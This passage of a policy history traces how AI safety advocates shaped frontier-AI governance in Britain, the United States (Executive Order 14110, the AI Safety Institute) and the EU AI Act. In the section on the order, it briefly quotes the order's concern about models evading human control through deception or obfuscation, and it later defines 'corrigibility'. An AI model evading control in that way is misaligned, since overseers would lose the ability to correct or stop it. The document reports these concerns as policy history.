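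Narayan defended the omission at the Labour conference weeks later. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites a lawyer who thought Narayan had overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner, and a developer that pays for licences may train as it likes. Narayan's argument also does not apply to models that companies train abroad and offer to British users, which is how nearly all frontier models reach the country.

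Two parliamentary committees disagreed with him. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. In a press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it added that no British regulator can test a system before release or prevent its release, and called for a single AI regulator. The committee's evidence concerns sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, the discipline of workers and face recognition in public places. This suggests that the safety faction had not found a second platform there, even though Sobel chairs the committee. The committee 

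supported duties for developers, which the faction had wanted since 2023, because of the present harms that critics had accused the faction of neglecting.

The second committee came closer to the faction's concerns. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs from three parties identified ten gaps in British safeguards. No law entitles the state to examine a model, obliges a company to report an incident or allows an official to halt a deployment. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit a release and suspend a service. Those powers go well beyond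 anything ministers have proposed since 2023. The government does not have to introduce a bill that a select committee recommends.

On 20 November the government answered the human rights committee by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, much as the white paper had done three and a half years earlier. Burnham's tone changed ten days later, when he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" because systems that improve their successors without human involvement had come much closer. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also cites another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

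Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attributed Burnham's change of mind to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said had involved AI tools, and to the letter from the AI Security Institute. The letter is the best sign that the gains of 2023 lasted. Burnham was the third prime minister since Bletchley, counting Sunak, and a body that safety advocates had helped to design was advising him on loss of control from inside the state, using its own evidence. Haas expected experts to keep their influence in this way. Because the cyberattack came at the same time, nobody can say how much the letter alone would have influenced him.

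His proposed remedy again needs no British law. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he admitted the existing approach might not always be enough. When MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 summit is in November 2027, and the government has set no date for a bill.

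## Washington, 2023 to 2025: influence through the executive branch and its reversal

In the United States, as in Britain, almost everything the safety faction gained in 2023 came from the executive branch. Joe Biden's administration obtained promises from AI companies in July, issued an executive order on AI on 30 October and announced an AI safety institute two days later. Congress held hearings but passed no law on frontier AI. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it without one, as Donald Trump did with Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

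### Donors, fellows and think tanks

The network's main donor in Washington was Open Philanthropy, whose money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, traced much of its spending. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. The two grants made up nearly all of the think tank's funding.

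CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior technology and security posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He then became head of RAND, a research organisation that runs several centres for the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* records an April 2023 gift of $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to RAND, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures lists another $10.5 million on the same terms that October, and Open Philanthropy (2024) announced a further $2.5 million.

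While in the White House, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and non-profits. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reconstructs the arrangement from records released under freedom of information law. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so in his case the public bore the cost. Buchanan helped design the limits on exports of advanced chips to China and later became Biden's special adviser on AI. He told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

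Donors paid more directly for the fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places specialists in AI and biosecurity in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022, when Horizon's founders were still working as consultants to Open Philanthropy. By October 2023 more than a dozen AI fellows had posts. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who worked on AI legislation with Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow, though Young's dealt mainly with biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at RAND and CSET. Founders Pledge's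 *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, later counted more than 50 placements.

Outside money had paid for government staff before. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, indirectly paid people in the White House science office. Older fellowship programmes, such as that of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had also sent experts to Congress. The sums were also modest compared with corporate lobbying. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. The safety network was distinctive because it concentrated on one subject at a time when few congressional offices had anyone who understood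 it.

### Company promises and Senate forums

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models inside and outside the company before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and develop ways to label AI-generated content. The tests were to cover biological risks, cyber risks and a model's ability to copy itself, all long-standing concerns of safety researchers. They were also to cover bias and discrimination. Eight more companies joined in September.

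These promises are weak evidence of the faction's power. Several of the companies already tested their models this way, and the promises set no penalty for stopping. The White House accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 was also voluntary.

In the Senate, Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. The first brought together technology executives, union leaders, researchers and civil rights advocates. Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows there, who worked in the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. One of the later forums dealt with catastrophic risk. But when Schumer and the three senators published their conclusions in May 2024, they mainly asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, and left the Senate's committees to draft safety rules. The licensing system that Blumenthal proposed with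 the Republican Josh Hawley never came to a vote.

The debate over licensing shows the limits of the network's access. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked under Biden, sent a licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Matheny publicly recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported it. Despite this backing from experts, sympathetic staff and a leading company, the proposal got no further than the agenda, because its supporters could not win the votes of senators who disliked regulation.

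### From testimony to Executive Order 14110

The faction had more success with a duty to report large training runs. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the commerce secretary to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process, who owned the model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and how they secured the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or do something dangerous.

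Until the department set other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence.

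Matheny developed the proposal over three statements to Congress. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), his statement of 8 March, he suggested only that the government consider tracking where high-performance hardware went and what people used it for. By 19 April, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he wanted the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. His example of a large training run was one above 10^27 "bit operations". In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 22 June, he gave the figure as 10^26 operations.

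The change from 10^27 to 10^26 probably wasn't a tenfold tightening. American chip export rules measure performance by multiplying the number of operations by the bit length of the numbers processed. If Matheny counted the same way, 10^27 bit operations would equal about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, slightly below his later threshold of 10^26.

Four months after the June hearing, the order set the same threshold, used the legal instrument that Matheny had named in April, and imposed duties on both clusters and training runs. The matching number alone is weak evidence of influence, because 10^26 is a round figure just above the largest training runs of the time, and anyone who wanted to cover only the next generation of models might have picked it. The combination is much less likely to be a coincidence. Officials or other advisers clearly also worked on the provision, since Matheny's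 testimony contains no separate threshold for biological models, and the order measures clusters by computing speed, while he counted chips.

The order's definition of a dual-use model is further evidence of the influence of the safety faction's ideas. One of its three examples of a serious danger is a model that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Officials worried about weapons and hackers did not need that clause, but it describes a problem that researchers concerned about loss of control had been writing about for years.

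RAND's part in drafting the order is only partly documented. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny asking for details. By Cruz's account, Matheny had acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House with it. A RAND spokesperson later said this help consisted of initial recommendations for some provisions. A December 2023 Politico article that relied on anonymous sources described a larger role. It reported that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duty. The public testimony is consistent with that report but cannot confirm who wrote which sentence.

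Cruz also claimed that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). The two texts cover mostly the same subjects, but the order required much less of companies.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Report large clusters, secure them, and check the identity of customers who run very large computations | Required reports on clusters; planned identity checks for foreign customers only |
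| Make developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Made developers report what protection they had |
| Have independent assessors examine frontier models before training and release, and hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report the results of their own tests |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Created no general safe harbour |
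| Check the identity of customers for gene synthesis, and screen orders for dangerous sequences (two recommendations) | Planned screening standards and tied federal research funding to them |

Alstott had compared the independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, but the final order contained nothing similar. It gave the government information but gave no official the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

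Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI without the safety faction. His science office had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and many Democrats regretted that Congress had left social media unregulated. National security officials also had their own reasons to want to know who was training powerful models. Their interest is the best rival explanation for the reporting duty, but it is hard to separate from the faction's influence. Buchanan was one of those officials and had come from CSET, while Matheny and Alstott had worked in the same White House before they went to RAND. Haas described experts who gain influence by joining the bureaucracy. In this case, the outside advisers and some of the officials they advised belonged to the same professional circle. Without these people, the order would probably still have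 dealt with security, but a reporting duty based on training computation would have been less likely in 2023.

The faction had therefore shaped a binding rule, though one that rested on the president's authority alone. It is less clear whether the rule was enforced. The White House said in January 2024 that it was using the Defense Production Act to compel reports. In September the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required the reports quarterly, but it had not completed the regulation when Biden left office. The department did not publish any company's reports, and most outside estimates put the largest models released by then below the threshold.

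### Did catastrophic risk crowd out other concerns?

The critics Politico interviewed thought the network was distracting Washington from harms AI was already causing. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Blueprint, feared that Congress would take up AI only once and would focus on speculative dangers when it did.

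They also suspected that the policies would benefit the companies closest to the donors. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. One of Open Philanthropy's programme officers sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny was a member of a trust that oversees the company. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the few firms that could cope with it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests.

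Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not select people for their views on long-term risk and did not direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that the organization also funded people who did not share its concerns, and that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies but not smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

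The order itself gives little support to the crowding-out claim. In *By the Numbers* (2023), Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, counted 150 separate requirements in the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* has sections on bias and civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, as well as safety. Public Citizen, which had helped to organise a briefing in Congress on AI's existing threats to civil rights, also describes a wide range of subjects in *EO on AI*.

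The provisions on these subjects required the labour secretary to consult unions and then publish principles for employers on job losses, working conditions and the monitoring of employees. The attorney general had to coordinate enforcement of civil rights laws against discrimination by automated systems and report on the use of AI in sentencing, bail and policing. The health secretary had to plan for the use of algorithms in public benefits, including ways for people to appeal to a human reviewer. These provisions closely match what Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted the federal government to work on.

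The critics have a stronger case on legal force. The order created a new reporting duty for companies building the largest models, while most of its labour and civil rights provisions directed agencies to write guidance or apply existing law. But the order also led to rules on discrimination that bound the government more tightly than the reporting duty bound AI companies. In March 2024, the White House budget office required federal agencies to test AI affecting people's rights for discrimination, and to stop using systems that failed to meet the standards.

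As for the leading companies, the order contained no licensing system, and smaller developers fell far below its reporting threshold, as Levine had said they would under such rules. It also directed agencies to promote competition in AI. The companies themselves disagreed about licensing, which Altman wanted and Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed. Contrary to what Venkatasubramanian had feared, Congress passed no law against catastrophic risk, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with a present harm, the publication of sexual images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

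The complaint about disclosure is stronger. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. Horizon's fellowship page no longer contained this language by the time Politico reported on it. David Skaggs, a former chair of the congressional ethics office's board, wanted full disclosure of where such staff came from. The fellows may well have given independent advice, but people outside those offices could not easily find out who paid for it.

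### An institute without a statute

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, on the first day of the Bletchley summit. The government placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Biden's order had given NIST much of the work the institute would do, including guidance on red-teaming, though it had not created the institute by name.

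The institute's director was Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser from the White House. In April 2024 the department named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. At OpenAI he had helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback, and he had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR. His appointment put one of the safety faction's best-known researchers inside the American government. Other leaders of the institute specialised in human rights and the social effects of technology.

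In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested models from both companies. Companies took part voluntarily, as in Britain, and the American institute had a much smaller budget than the British one.

The institute's supporters saw that it was vulnerable without a basis in law. Committees in both houses of Congress approved bills in 2024 that would have established the institute or a similar centre in law, and in October more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups urged Congress to pass one before the end of the year. Neither bill became law. The measure had support from industry and from members of both parties, so its failure is strong evidence that Congress was willing to pass little legislation on AI in those years.

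### What survived January 2025

The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order because, it said, the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Cruz's letter two months later helps explain the second charge. He attacked the order mainly as a plan for censorship, called NIST's standards "woke" and linked RAND's work on AI to its earlier research on disinformation, but said little about loss of control. The order had combined the faction's reporting duty with policies on equity and discrimination, and Republicans rejected all of it.

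Three days after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. Agencies had already finished much of the work it required because most of its deadlines fell within a year. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* found that agencies had become better at carrying out and reporting on such requirements. The revocation immediately removed the basis for the duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but it could not undo published guidance and reports in the same way. State laws later adopted the same threshold.

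Kelly left the institute in February, the same month Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre stayed in NIST and remained the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. Its evaluations would focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks were to assess AI systems from rival countries and to oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

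The new administration kept the functions it could use for its own aims. Tests for dangerous capabilities served national security, tests of Chinese models served competition with Beijing, and neither imposed a duty on American companies. House Science Committee (2026) describes the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a response to Trump's January order, with three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan kept CAISI involved in evaluating frontier models, although the administration also supported a moratorium on state AI laws. The budget office likewise replaced Biden's rules on government use of AI but kept safeguards for systems with a high impact on people.

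The British institute followed the same pattern, keeping its money by emphasising security. The American centre lost more because the presidency changed party and the new government had campaigned against the policy. A team able to test frontier models still existed in 2025. It had probably survived because the companies, the security agencies and the White House all had some use for it, and the safety faction had little say.

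Horizon survived as well. Its programme did not depend on any executive order, and it could offer specialists to whichever party held office. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide to the administration's offices, shows that by 2026 Horizon was preparing people to work under Trump. The guide accompanied a new AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who wanted to work on AI security in government.

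### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was one of the few groups that openly asked Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risk. It proposed licensing with independent audits, emergency powers, changes to liability law, and smaller measures such as whistleblower protection. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and organised eight briefings. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

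A former staff member later wrote about the closure, saying that the group had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and disagreed over its direction, and that two founding members had left early. The writer also blamed donors for setting too high a bar for advocacy. By this account, less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding went to advocacy, and AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. Donors worried that clumsy campaigning could make the issue partisan or lead to a bad rule. American tax law was another obstacle because donors cannot deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby.

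The writer did not claim to know what the group had achieved. The group had persuaded three offices to accept changes to draft bills, including wider powers for a safety office, and had endorsed about a dozen bills. The funding estimates deserve some caution because they come from someone who wanted donors to give more to advocacy. Even so, they correct the impression that the network had unlimited money to influence Congress. Its donors had paid generously for research and for people who could advise legislators, but had given much less for people who could openly press legislators to vote for a law.

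### Was the policy window too small?

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that the political opening after ChatGPT was too small for what safety advocates attempted. Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, published the essay in December 2024, after Trump's election but before the revocation. He thought that advocates had spent political capital on binding rules for dangers that had not yet appeared, and made organised enemies who would act more quickly next time. Such rules impose burdens immediately, before anyone can see their benefits. He would have used the period to build, fund and legally protect the AI safety institutes, so that they could speak with authority when the risks became more concrete.

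He was particularly concerned about warnings that sounded more urgent than the evidence justified. Alstott's testimony is an example. He told senators in September 2023 that existing models could already help non-state actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Four months later RAND published an experiment in which teams planning a biological attack did not do statistically significantly better with the language models of the time than with the internet alone. The experiment measured the quality of plans and did not rule out danger from later models, but a sceptical legislator could now cite RAND's own experiment against Alstott's testimony.

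The events of 2025 support much of this argument. Biden's order was revoked, as Leicht had feared, partly because of partisan hostility to its other contents. The testing institute, which imposed no duties, outlasted the reporting rule. Leicht had also warned that the institute's association with a contested order made it vulnerable, and it did lose its name, its director and part of its purpose.

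His alternative is less convincing as an account of what was possible in Washington. Supporters tried to protect the institute by law, with the backing of the companies it tested, but Congress let the bills lapse. More effort might have changed that, but it is hard to see how giving up the reporting duty would have won the missing votes, since Biden had created the duty without going through Congress. Without binding rules, the institute would also have had no more power over companies than its British counterpart.

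Leicht acknowledged that his advice depends on how AI develops. If capabilities grow smoothly and cause medium-sized accidents first, advocates can wait for better evidence. If capabilities jump without much warning, or if 2023 was the only chance, then the mistake was asking for too little. He also left out a difference between the two branches of government. Congress may never have been open to legislation, whereas the White House was open to much of what RAND had proposed. But the order was in force for less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department needed more than ten of them just to propose the regulation that would have made the order's reporting duty routine.

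## The European Union, 2021 to 2026: general-purpose models enter the AI Act

The European Union put its rules for the most capable models in a statute, the AI Act, which is much harder to undo than Biden's executive order was. The European Commission must propose any change, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must approve it. Safety groups began lobbying on the Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. At that time, the draft contained almost nothing they wanted.

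### A draft about uses

The Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, was modelled on EU product safety law, under which the maker of a toy or a lift must show that it is safe for its intended purpose. The draft therefore sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Chatbot providers had to make sure users knew they were dealing with an AI system, and most other systems faced no new duties.

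A model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write advertisements, answer medical questions or produce computer code, had no single intended purpose. The draft applied to it only when a company built it into a high-risk system. The duties then fell mainly on that company, which would have to vouch for a model it had not trained and could not inspect. The subtitle of *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

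Few officials thought this gap mattered in 2021. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger had earlier tried to raise the subject. He asked the Commission's expert group on AI to draw red lines for artificial general intelligence and for systems that people could no longer understand or control, but without success.

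### Safety groups before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (4 August 2021) asked legislators to take account of AI's full and future risks. One of its examples was GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with violence. On 10 August, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) welcomed the Commission's plan in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, whose signatories included Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, began studying rules for general-purpose models the same year.

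In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added an article on "general purpose AI systems". It nearly exempted developers, because selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act. The timing would allow for some influence by the groups, but the content makes that less likely.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then tried to replace the exemption with legal duties. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) put general-purpose systems first, and two months later *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) gave legislators fully drafted articles. These would require developers to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and have an outside body assess each system before sale. FLI stressed that small European firms would otherwise carry the legal burden for models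 built by large American and Chinese companies, and it did not include extinction among its arguments. It took the point about small firms from ALLAI, a group focused on responsible AI.

FLI said that Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament (MEP), had suggested a version of its approach in a draft opinion. However, FLI's definition of a general-purpose system is poor evidence of influence, because FLI copied its list of functions, from speech recognition to translation, from the Council's Slovenian text.

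In October 2022 FLI published a letter in which ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, asked for duties that developers would have to meet before releasing their models. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) quotes their argument that these duties would affect only a handful of well-resourced companies. A year earlier, Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of alliance between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones.

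The governments adopted their joint position on 6 December 2022. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would decide later how, and developers could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. Governments had already been negotiating the text for months when ChatGPT came out six days earlier, so its release can't explain why they accepted the principle that developers should have duties, but it helps explain why that principle became much stronger in 2023.

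### Parliament's turn

In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act, proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk by default. Voss objected that this would catch many harmless activities. In April Amba Kak, Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers argued in a brief published by the AI Now Institute that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and must not be exempt. The brief had more than 50 signatories. They wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI because of harms that already existed, so pressure for rules did not come from the safety faction alone.

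Parliament settled on a compromise in June. Article 28b of that text would have required every developer of a "foundation model" to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with independent experts involved. The model would also have had to reach appropriate levels of "corrigibility". The term comes from AI safety research, where it describes a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Its presence suggests that somebody familiar with that research helped with the draft. The final Act does not use the term.

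*FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) went further, asking for certification by accredited outside auditors, "know-your-customer" checks on companies that build on a model, and a new EU agency that developers would have to notify of planned releases. It also opposed dividing general-purpose systems into classes, since developers might change how they sold a model to qualify for the lighter class. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published on 27 September 2023, instead proposed three tiers, with the strictest duties for about ten developers of cutting-edge models. It suggested sorting models by the amount of computation used to train them until better measures existed.

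### How much each side could spend

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the technology industry's declared budgets for lobbying the EU rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to October, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about a tenth with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These records do not count safety groups separately, but those groups had at most 13 of the Commission meetings, compared with ten for Google alone.

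The group that compiled these figures wants tighter controls on lobbying, and the figures are imperfect. The budgets cover all EU technology policy, officials may leave meetings out of the register, and a manufacturer that uses AI counts as industry even if it supports duties for developers. Still, the written proposals show a similar imbalance. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions, while FLI's position paper of July 2023 was 13 pages long.

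Companies and non-profits both rated mandatory requirements for AI as important in a Commission consultation held in 2020. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, businesses rated the importance of such requirements at 4.18, academic institutions at 4.54 and non-governmental organisations at 4.72. The consultation measured opinions and came before the dispute over general-purpose models, so it cannot show who had influence. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which fits what happened in France and Germany three years later.

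### France, Germany and Italy

France hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up that raised €105 million four weeks after its founding in 2023, would become a European competitor to OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the foundation-model rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped initiate a letter from about 150 European companies, which warned of disproportionate costs. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had raised $500 million to develop language models, and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, linked Europe's competitiveness to developing AI at home.

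By October 2023 negotiators were discussing tiers, including one for "very capable foundation models" with regular outside vetting. In November France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct without immediate penalties. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributed the three governments' stance to lobbying by the largest American companies. National industrial policy explains their stance at least as well. The American companies also did not all want what the French government wanted. Microsoft told governments in October that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, which meant accepting some rules for its partner OpenAI. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose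 AI* (2023) opposed a separate tier for widely used systems and any threshold based on computation. If there had to be an upper tier, Google wanted it defined by performance tests, with the details left to voluntary codes.

Three days of talks ended in a deal on 8 December. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document their models, give information to companies building on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them and run adversarial tests, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

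The upper tier survived mainly because the governments could not pass the Act without Parliament, which refused to drop the tier. Both sides were also short of time, as European elections were due in June 2024 and failure would have endangered nearly three years of work on the Act. The compromise also placed little burden on the French and German companies. Nobody thought that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had trained a model above the threshold, and developers who published their models openly, as Mistral did, were exempt from some of the lower tier's documentation requirements. The three governments' objections probably shaped the upper tier's narrow scope more than the safety groups did.

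### What 10^25 operations means

The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the 10^26 in the executive order that Biden signed five weeks before the deal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls the order the first living example of such a threshold, but European negotiators were already considering figures between 10^21 and 10^26.

A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. At that speed, 10,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and 290 days to reach 10^26.

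The total computation used to train a typical language model is roughly six times the number of parameters (its adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its total is about 3.3 × 10^24. OpenAI and xAI have not published these numbers for GPT-4 and Grok 3, so only outside estimates exist.

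| Model | Estimated operations | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted ten commercial models above 10^24 operations, from six companies, just before the final talks. Only two exceeded 10^25, GPT-4 and probably one from the start-up Inflection, and none exceeded 10^26. The memo recommended binding duties starting at 10^24. It estimated that complying with Parliament's Article 28b would cost 1.34 per cent of the €61 million needed to build a model of that size, and 0.22 per cent of the €457 million for GPT-4. These were rough estimates from an advocate of strict rules. They included generous staff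 costs but left out launch delays and legal uncertainty, which companies tend to fear more than staff costs.

Google's main objection to the threshold, made in 2023, was that better methods would let developers match an older model's performance with less computation. DeepSeek-V3 supports this objection, because it performed about as well as leading Western models while using a third of the EU threshold's training computation. The Act partly allows for this problem. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk, and the Commission can change the threshold.

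### The proposals and the adopted text

| Proposal | Outcome in the Act |
|---|---|
| FLI: outside certification before sale | Developers evaluate their own models; no certification |
| FLI: checks on companies that build on a model | Not adopted |
| FLI: the same duties for all general-purpose models | Two tiers |
| FLI: a new EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission |
| The Future Society: an upper tier sorted by training computation, with a measure that can be updated | Adopted |
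| The Future Society: binding duties from 10^24 operations | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 |
| Google: no computation threshold | Rejected |
| Google: a code of practice written with industry | Adopted, alongside binding duties |

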